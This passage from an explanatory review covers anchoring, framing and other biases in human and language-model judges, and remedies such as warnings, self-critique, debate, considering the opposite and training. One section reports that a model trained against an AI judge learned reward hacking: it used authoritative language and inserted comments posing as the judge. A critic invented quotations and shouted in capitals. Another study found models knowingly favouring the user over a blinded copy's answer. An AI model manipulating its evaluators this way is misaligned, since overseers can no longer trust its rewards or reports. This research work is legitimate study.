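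The warning also raised the judge's scores from 4.25 to 4.50 when there was nothing to disregard. Comparing the warned judge's 4.04 with the original 4.25 would have made the warning seem to halve the effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues avoided this mistake by also running the warned judge without the extra information.

The same warning worked better when GPT-4.1 had to sort marketing messages into three categories of compliance. On 219 messages, seeing a wrong label cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the label, though the data are consistent with a loss of up to 5 points. On seven messages, the judge still switched from the right label to the wrong one it had seen, but gains on other messages offset these errors.

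An older classifier had mislabelled another 222 messages. Seeing the old label reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages by 10.4 percentage points without the warning and by 7.2 points with it, so about 70% of the effect remained. Perhaps a warning helps more with labels than with essay scores because the judge can check a label against the message but can't determine from an essay whether it deserves 4.0 or 4.4.

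### Reasoning before answering

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models with questions such as how many fjords Norway has, after asking whether the number was above or below 2,500. Other questions followed an irrelevant remark about a slot machine stopping on some number. Anchors had a clear effect on 22% to 61% of the questions, depending on the model. Two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, had the lowest rates, at 22% and 25%. But GPT-4o, which doesn't do this, had a rate of only 27%, so the advantage may come from general ability.

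The researchers also tried remedies on two small models. When asked to think carefully, the models were anchored on slightly more questions, 37% instead of 35% for one and 43% instead of 40% for the other. Giving them a second try did not help either.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) made a fairer comparison by pairing each reasoning model with a closely related model that did not reason, or with the same model with reasoning switched off. Seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and versions of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3, answered 30 questions about management decisions. Anchors moved every model's answers in the expected direction, by 16% of the answer scale on average, and the reasoning models were no less biased overall. However, the reasoning was short. Even when allowed 8,192 tokens (word fragments), Claude used about 620 and GPT-5.1 about 118, so the study provides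 little evidence about models that reason at length.

Telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring by about a tenth. The reduction appeared in all five anchoring questions but, with so few questions, fell just short of statistical significance.

Changing the frame moved all seven models in the opposite direction to people, by an average of 34% of the scale. Kraishan suggests that training models to give answers people prefer may have pushed them past neutrality, though the study did not test this. An audit that looked only for the human pattern would miss this reversed effect. By contrast, Kapetanovic and colleagues report that in moral decisions, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found in 2025 that framing shifted models' responses by 45%, compared with 5% for people.

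Results also vary between models given the same task. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), models read a claimed count of the errors in a passage, then looked for them. GPT-5.4 and two Claude models followed the count closely even when it was false, while two Gemini models were much less affected. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) illustrates that results also depend on how researchers set up the test. It uses 2,430 ways of testing nine models for anchoring, which vary the wording, the distance of the anchor and the treatment of extreme answers. A single experiment is therefore weak evidence about models in general.

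*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that models confident in an answer resist anchors even when the answer is wrong, while unsure models are susceptible even when they are accurate. In this respect the models resemble Wilson and colleagues' students, who were anchored mainly when they knew little about the question.

### Long, confident and learned answers

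AI judges tend to prefer answers that are longer or sound more certain. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 such biases and found that even strong judges remained highly susceptible to several of them.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two remedies on three language models acting as judges. The standard prompt already told the judge to avoid "any potential bias". One remedy added a warning that named and described the particular bias. The other kept the standard prompt, then had the model check its own verdict for that bias and decide again. The table shows how often the judges chose the correct answer.

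| Bias | Judge | Standard prompt | Specific warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Length | gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Length | Gemma 4 | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Confidence | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Confidence | gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Confidence | Gemma 4 | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
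| Authority | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Authority | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Authority | Gemma 4 | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Warning a judge about length made almost no difference. Warning it about confident language halved the errors of the two weaker judges, and warning it about invented citations cut errors by 40% to 56%. We can't tell from these figures what share of each bias's effect remained, because no judge graded the same answers without the slant, and some of the errors would have happened anyway.

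In the confidence and authority tests, only wrong answers were worded confidently or cited a study. A judge that rejected every answer citing a study would have scored 100% on the authority test. The warnings told judges that a plain or hesitant answer might still be right, but the tests could not detect overcorrection without correct answers that were also confident. A debate judge would see both right and wrong answers argued confidently. Self-critique has a different problem. A second look at a long solution might catch an arithmetic error whether or not the judge thinks about bias, so a higher score might not mean the judge was less biased.

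Self-critique sometimes failed even when the model had identified all the information it needed to correct its verdict. In one case, Claude had preferred an answer that cited Andrew Wakefield's retracted paper on vaccines and autism. In its critique, Claude called the paper fraudulent but kept its verdict, concluding that it had chosen the answer for its relevance and not its apparent authority. People in the bias blind spot studies defended their ratings similarly. Unlike people, Claude critiqued verdicts about equally well whether the prompt presented them as its own or as another model's.

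### A judge that debaters learn to exploit

These experiments used fixed slants, but a model in training can keep trying new ones until one works. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model earns reward when an AI judge approves its answers. Reward hacking means earning that reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training.

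Without an opponent, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. It learned to use authoritative language and to write comments in its solutions as if they came from the judge. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete.

In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model rewarded by an automatic answer checker reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. It matters more that accuracy did not collapse, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

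Every version of the judge's prompt, with and without a critic, included the instruction "Ignore persuasive language", so the experiments did not test that instruction separately. They do show that it was not enough to protect the judge when there was no critic. The experiments also did not separately test a more specific rule in the prompt, to reject any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it.

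The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit them to between 50 and 150 words. They think a critic would exploit the judge without some such limit. When they tested a weakened judge that could not reason before answering, the critic invented quotations and wrote in capitals, and the judge often accepted its claims. Letting the first debater reply made this judge more accurate, although the replies also used capitals and accusations.

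The critic's more convincing objections concerned skipped steps and unjustified claims, which a judge can check. The researchers do not know exactly why debate prevented the collapse. Their result suggests that an opponent can reduce the reward a model gets for manipulation during training, but it doesn't show that a judge can discount a confident tone once someone points it out.

### Judges who check and judges who summarise

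*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked at single verdicts instead of training. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the stronger model argued for its solution and no critic replied.

In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. In the other two pairings, the critic made no detectable difference. Accepting fewer wrong solutions matters for training because rewarding a wrong solution reinforces faulty reasoning.

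The judges in those two pairings often stopped checking the solution once they had a critic's view. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20b had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic and 16–31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's view as if it were testimony. But the critics in these pairings were also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the judge had little to gain by listening to them. Five pairings are too few to separate these two explanations.

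Further exchanges between the debaters gave no benefit beyond the critic's first statement, whereas an extra reply helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge during training. The judge's instructions mattered more. For one pairing, a simpler prompt cut the benefit of debate from 14.0 to 7.3 points on a combined measure of accuracy, mainly because it improved the judge's performance without a critic. Researchers who test only one prompt may therefore conclude that a judge needs debate when the problem is poor instructions.

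### Running the judge again without the influence

A person who has seen an anchor cannot judge the same case again without its influence, so nobody could have told Ms Green how much bias there was in her view of Mr Jones. A model in a new conversation has no memory of the last one unless someone supplies it, so researchers can give the same judge the same case with and without the influence and measure the bias in that case.

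Measuring a bias in a model judge takes many runs because the model's answers vary. Suppose a judge sides with a debater in 62 of 100 runs, but in only 48 of 100 after someone translates that debater's jargon into plain English. The jargon seems to raise the debater's win rate by 14 percentage points, but the plausible range is about 0 to 28. With 1,000 runs of each version and the same percentages, the range would be about 10 to 18.

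Researchers can measure an instruction's effect in the same way. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) sets up this comparison for hindsight bias in models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In one conversation, a model estimates how likely an outcome is. In a second, it is told that the outcome occurred and estimates what it would have predicted without knowing that. A third repeats the second but adds an instruction to set the outcome aside. The three answers give the share of the bias that remains after the instruction. But the scenarios are public, so a model may have learned the outcomes in training, and starting a new conversation would not remove that knowledge. The same problem would arise with claims that were repeated many times in the model's training text.

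If a judge can be run without the biasing information, there is little reason to ask it to correct for that information. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out irrelevant scores where possible. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models, like people, cannot work out what they would have said without a piece of information. Models can query a fresh copy of themselves that has not seen it, but they sometimes knowingly overrode the copy's answer in the user's favour.

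Someone still has to decide what to remove, which is easy for a random number but harder for a slant that runs through a whole argument. Translating jargon may lose a distinction that matters, and a model that edits the transcript may share the judge's bias. An earlier score might also be real evidence. Running the judge again without the score can show whether it changed the verdict, but can't show whether the judge was right to use it.

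Framing is even harder to deal with, because every version of the question has a frame. A language model judge can read each description in a fresh conversation, without the memory that led many of LeBoeuf and Shafir's students to repeat their first choice. But if its two answers differ, which one to keep is no clearer than it would be with a person.

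## Training and procedures that do not rely on a warning

Unlike a language model, a person who has seen an anchor or heard an outcome cannot judge the case afresh. In the notation used for the teacher's marks, a warning is meant to improve b*, the person's estimate of the bias. Other remedies are meant to reduce b, the bias itself, by changing what people see or what they do before they answer. For example, people can list reasons against their first answer without knowing how biased they are.

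### Considering the opposite

*Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared asking people to consider the opposite with simply asking them to be fair, in two experiments with 150 participants. In one, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read research for and against its value as a deterrent. People usually find research more convincing when it supports their own side. Some participants were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had supported the other side. The second instruction reduced the bias more.

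In the other experiment, participants tested an impression of someone's personality. People who want to know whether somebody is an extravert tend to ask questions that would make almost anyone sound like one. Asking participants to consider the opposite again helped more than asking them to be fair, and so did materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. The request to be fair made the researchers' hopes at least as obvious, so a wish to please them is unlikely to explain the difference. Trying to be fair may do little because people tend to think they already are, as the bias blind spot studies found.

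Considering the opposite should also reduce anchoring if the selective accessibility model is right. A high price may make a mechanic think of a car's sound engine, and asking the mechanic what is wrong with the price should also bring the car's rust to mind.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested whether thinking of arguments against an anchor reduces its effect. Their subjects were 60 German car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years' experience. An experimenter arrived in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett and asked whether a small bump was still worth fixing. He told some of the experts that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and told others about 5,000, then asked whether that was too high or too low. Next he asked for their own valuation. Before half of the experts answered, he said that a friend thought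 the low price too low, or the high price too high, and asked what argued against that price.

| Price the experimenter suggested | Average valuation, no reasons requested | Average valuation after giving reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap | 1,043 | 347 |

About a third of the anchoring effect remained (347 ÷ 1,043 = 0.33). The reduction was statistically significant, but that fraction is imprecise because each group had only 15 experts. The extra question also included the friend's opinion, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of hearing a second opinion from the effect of being asked for reasons.

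Alternatively, the experts may have felt free to contradict a customer only after being asked the question. Mussweiler and colleagues think this unlikely because the question also raised valuations among experts who had heard the low price, and a customer is unlikely to be offended by hearing that his car is worth more than he thought.

In a second experiment, they told the 31 students that the anchors were random, so politeness should not have affected the estimates. The students estimated the chances that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and that Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated to stand in it. Each student compared one of these chances with 80% and the other with 20%. Before estimating, some listed three reasons why each event would happen, some listed three reasons why it would not, and the rest listed none.

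Giving reasons moved the estimates but did not measurably weaken the effect of the anchors. Without reasons, estimates were 0.76 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the answers are) higher after the high anchor than after the low one. The gap was 0.77 among students who argued that the events would happen and 0.41 among those who argued that they would not, and these differences are well within chance. Among students who argued against their anchor, the high anchor went with the lower estimates. Those who saw 80% and argued against the event averaged −0.26, while those who saw 20% and argued for it averaged 0.12, which gives a remaining share of −0.5. Each group had only about ten students, so this reversal may be a fluke.

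These results suggest that the reasons counteracted the bias, but nothing guarantees that they will do so by the right amount. Mussweiler and colleagues argue that people who consider the opposite do not need to know the direction or size of their bias. But someone has to decide which figure to argue against, and in the car experiment the experimenter's question specified it. The researchers also accept that considering the opposite can distort an initially accurate judgement.

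The remedy has better support than the explanation of why it works. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (2016) cites earlier evidence of one-sided recall, in which people who had compared the average price of a car with a high figure were quicker to recognise words associated with luxury cars. However, the failed replication by Harris and colleagues counts against the one-sided recall theory. Thinking of reasons against an anchor could also help in other ways, such as by making people adjust further from it.

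In a much larger test, *Designing to Debias*, Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020) asked 1,221 British public managers and employees how many days staff should have to answer citizens' emails, and how they would rate an employee's performance. Each question came with an anchor. Giving two reasons why the anchor was inappropriate reduced its effect, even in an online survey with no researcher present, though an exploratory analysis suggested that the benefit depended on the context. An earlier attempt to educate public servants about anchoring had failed, and Röseler and colleagues found no benefit from forewarnings in their replications. These studies used different tasks, so they do not directly compare warnings with reasons.

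The anchor for the performance rating was the employee's rating from the previous year, which is often useful evidence. Two managers who see different past ratings and then give more similar new ones have not necessarily become more accurate. To test accuracy, researchers would have to know how well the employee had performed.

### Practice with feedback

Considering the opposite works only when someone remembers to do it. Training is supposed to prepare people for occasions when nobody prompts them.

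*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared a 30-minute video with a computer game that took about an hour, in two experiments funded by an American intelligence research agency. The video explained three biases, gave examples and suggested ways to avoid them. In the game, players acted as an amateur detective and made decisions that could show the same biases. After each level, they received practice problems and feedback on how biased their decisions had been. Both methods taught people to consider alternative explanations and evidence against their first view.

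The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (favouring evidence for existing beliefs) and the tendency to explain behaviour by character instead of circumstances. The second covered anchoring, assuming that other people think as one does, and judging probability by resemblance to a typical case. The researchers tested people before the training, immediately after it, and again after 8 weeks in the first experiment and 12 in the second. The table shows how much of the original bias score remained.

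| Experiment | Training | Left straight afterwards | Left at the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Game | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| First | Video | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Second | Game | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Second | Video | 0.74 | 0.81 |

The game's personal feedback and practice seem to have made it more effective than the video overall, but not against anchoring. The game reduced anchoring by d = 0.70 at first and 0.63 after 12 weeks, while the video reduced it by 0.80 and 0.66. The game took twice as long as the video, so its advantage on other biases may come partly from the extra time.

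In the first experiment, people who had played the game made less biased judgements than those who had watched the video, even though they knew less about the biases. On a test of recognising the three biases and telling them apart, taken straight after training, the players scored 59 out of 100 and the video group scored 69.

Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement could come from taking similar tests repeatedly or from knowing what the researchers were looking for. About a fifth of those who finished the training did not take the later test.

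### A test that students did not recognise

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, dealt with some of these problems by hiding the test. They offered the first experiment's game to students at HEC Paris, a business school. In an ordinary class taught by different staff, the students also had to decide whether a racing team should enter a race despite a risk of engine failure, and nobody told them that this case was connected to the game. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Its story and prize money favoured racing, but anyone who compared two charts carefully could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold.

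Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. The trained students' rate was 13.4 percentage points lower, a reduction of about 19%, although the paper's abstract says they were 29% less likely to make the worse choice. The benefit did not clearly fade with time. Of the students who had trained more than six weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race, compared with 56.8% of those who had trained within the previous 11 days, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

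Students chose their own training sessions, and their group depended on whether the session fell before or after the class, so assignment was not random. Keener students may have signed up for earlier dates, and 22 of the untrained students never came to their session. Sellier and colleagues checked for this by comparing only students who played the game within three days of the class. In that comparison, 48.0% of the trained students and 72.7% of the untrained ones chose to race. The difference remained after they adjusted for grades and test scores. However, they had not preregistered the analysis.

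The right answer in this case was also the cautious one, so the training may have made students warier without making them better at reading evidence. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, although confidence did not statistically account for the result. Testing students on another case, one in which the team should race, would help to settle the question. In their written explanations, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07) but not significantly more against it, so there is no clear sign that they had been considering the opposite.

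### How far training carries over

Recent work suggests more modest benefits from training. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, reviewed 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Training reduced bias by an average of g = 0.26 compared with control groups (plausible range 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained ones. The reviewers rated every trial as having a high or unclear risk of bias in its methods, and were uncertain whether the benefits extend beyond the classroom.

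Experts can benefit too, at least briefly. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, gave about 40 minutes of training to 56 people who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for a European government, and to 116 students. The training was a short lecture and the racing case, this time done as a group exercise. Confirmation bias fell by a similar amount in both groups, but the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions. The researchers tested everyone straight afterwards and had no untrained group, so the experiment cannot show whether training improved the analysts' later risk assessments.

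The longest-lasting results come from a semester-long course. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared students in a critical thinking class with students in other philosophy classes, 397 in total. Teachers introduced a rule with an easy case, such as a teenager who stays in a failing relationship because of the effort already put into it. Once students agreed to the rule, they practised spotting where it applied in harder cases for the rest of the semester. Four of five biases fell by more than d = 0.80, and the improvement lasted at least 16 months. Students chose their own classes, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the researchers checked whether trained students had merely become more sceptical.

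The four biases were counting costs that cannot be recovered, inferring causes from correlations, overlooking alternatives, and forgetting that extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. A person can avoid each of these mistakes by applying a rule, but someone who has seen an anchor has no such rule for finding the right number. The course therefore gives little reason to expect that a semester of practice would reduce anchoring, the effect of repeated claims or hindsight bias as much.

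### Hiding information, or showing it later

Some forensic procedures control what examiners see and when they see it. A fingerprint examiner who looks at a suspect's clear print first may then find its features in a smudged mark from the crime scene. To prevent this, the examiner can study the mark alone and record what it shows before looking at the suspect's print. In 2021, Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka applied the same idea to expert decisions more generally in a procedure called linear sequential unmasking-expanded. A laboratory can also withhold facts that are irrelevant to the comparison, such as a confession.

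Misleading information can change an examiner's judgment, though the best-known demonstration is very small. In 2006, Dror and two colleagues gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to match some years before, and told them that the prints came from a famous misidentification. Four of the five changed their decision. The experiment did not test whether recording the evidence first would have protected them.

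When an influence is completely hidden from people, the remaining share of its effect is zero by definition, because they are all in the same position as an experiment's unexposed comparison group. The experiments on anchors and outcomes do not measure the harm of hiding something that turns out to matter, as a past performance rating might.

Showing information later avoids that loss, since the judge eventually sees everything. Writing down the first judgement also preserves it once the outcome is known, whereas Fischhoff's participants misremembered theirs as closer to the right answer. If an examiner changes the judgement after seeing the suspect's print, a colleague can see by how much and ask why. But an examiner who has misread a smudge might stick to that reading, as many of LeBoeuf and Shafir's students stuck to their first choice.

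### What an opponent could use

The request for reasons in the car experiment was a single question in an ordinary conversation, so a lawyer or debater could ask it too. Unlike a counter-anchor, which gives listeners another number, the question asks them to supply reasons themselves. However, listeners who only have to listen may not bother to answer, whereas the neuropsychologists in the hindsight study had to write their reasons down.

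An opponent also chooses which figure the listener argues against. In the election experiment, giving reasons moved people's estimates in whichever direction the researchers requested, so a debater could use the same question to make an accurate judgement less accurate. The designer of a debate can avoid this by making the judge write down a reason for each side before voting. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule on slanted AI debates.

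Only a designer can train the judge beforehand or control what the judge sees first. The judge has usually heard the number or the jargon by the time an opponent speaks. In court, though, a lawyer can ask the court to exclude an irrelevant figure before the jury hears it, but this would help little against a slant that runs through a whole argument.
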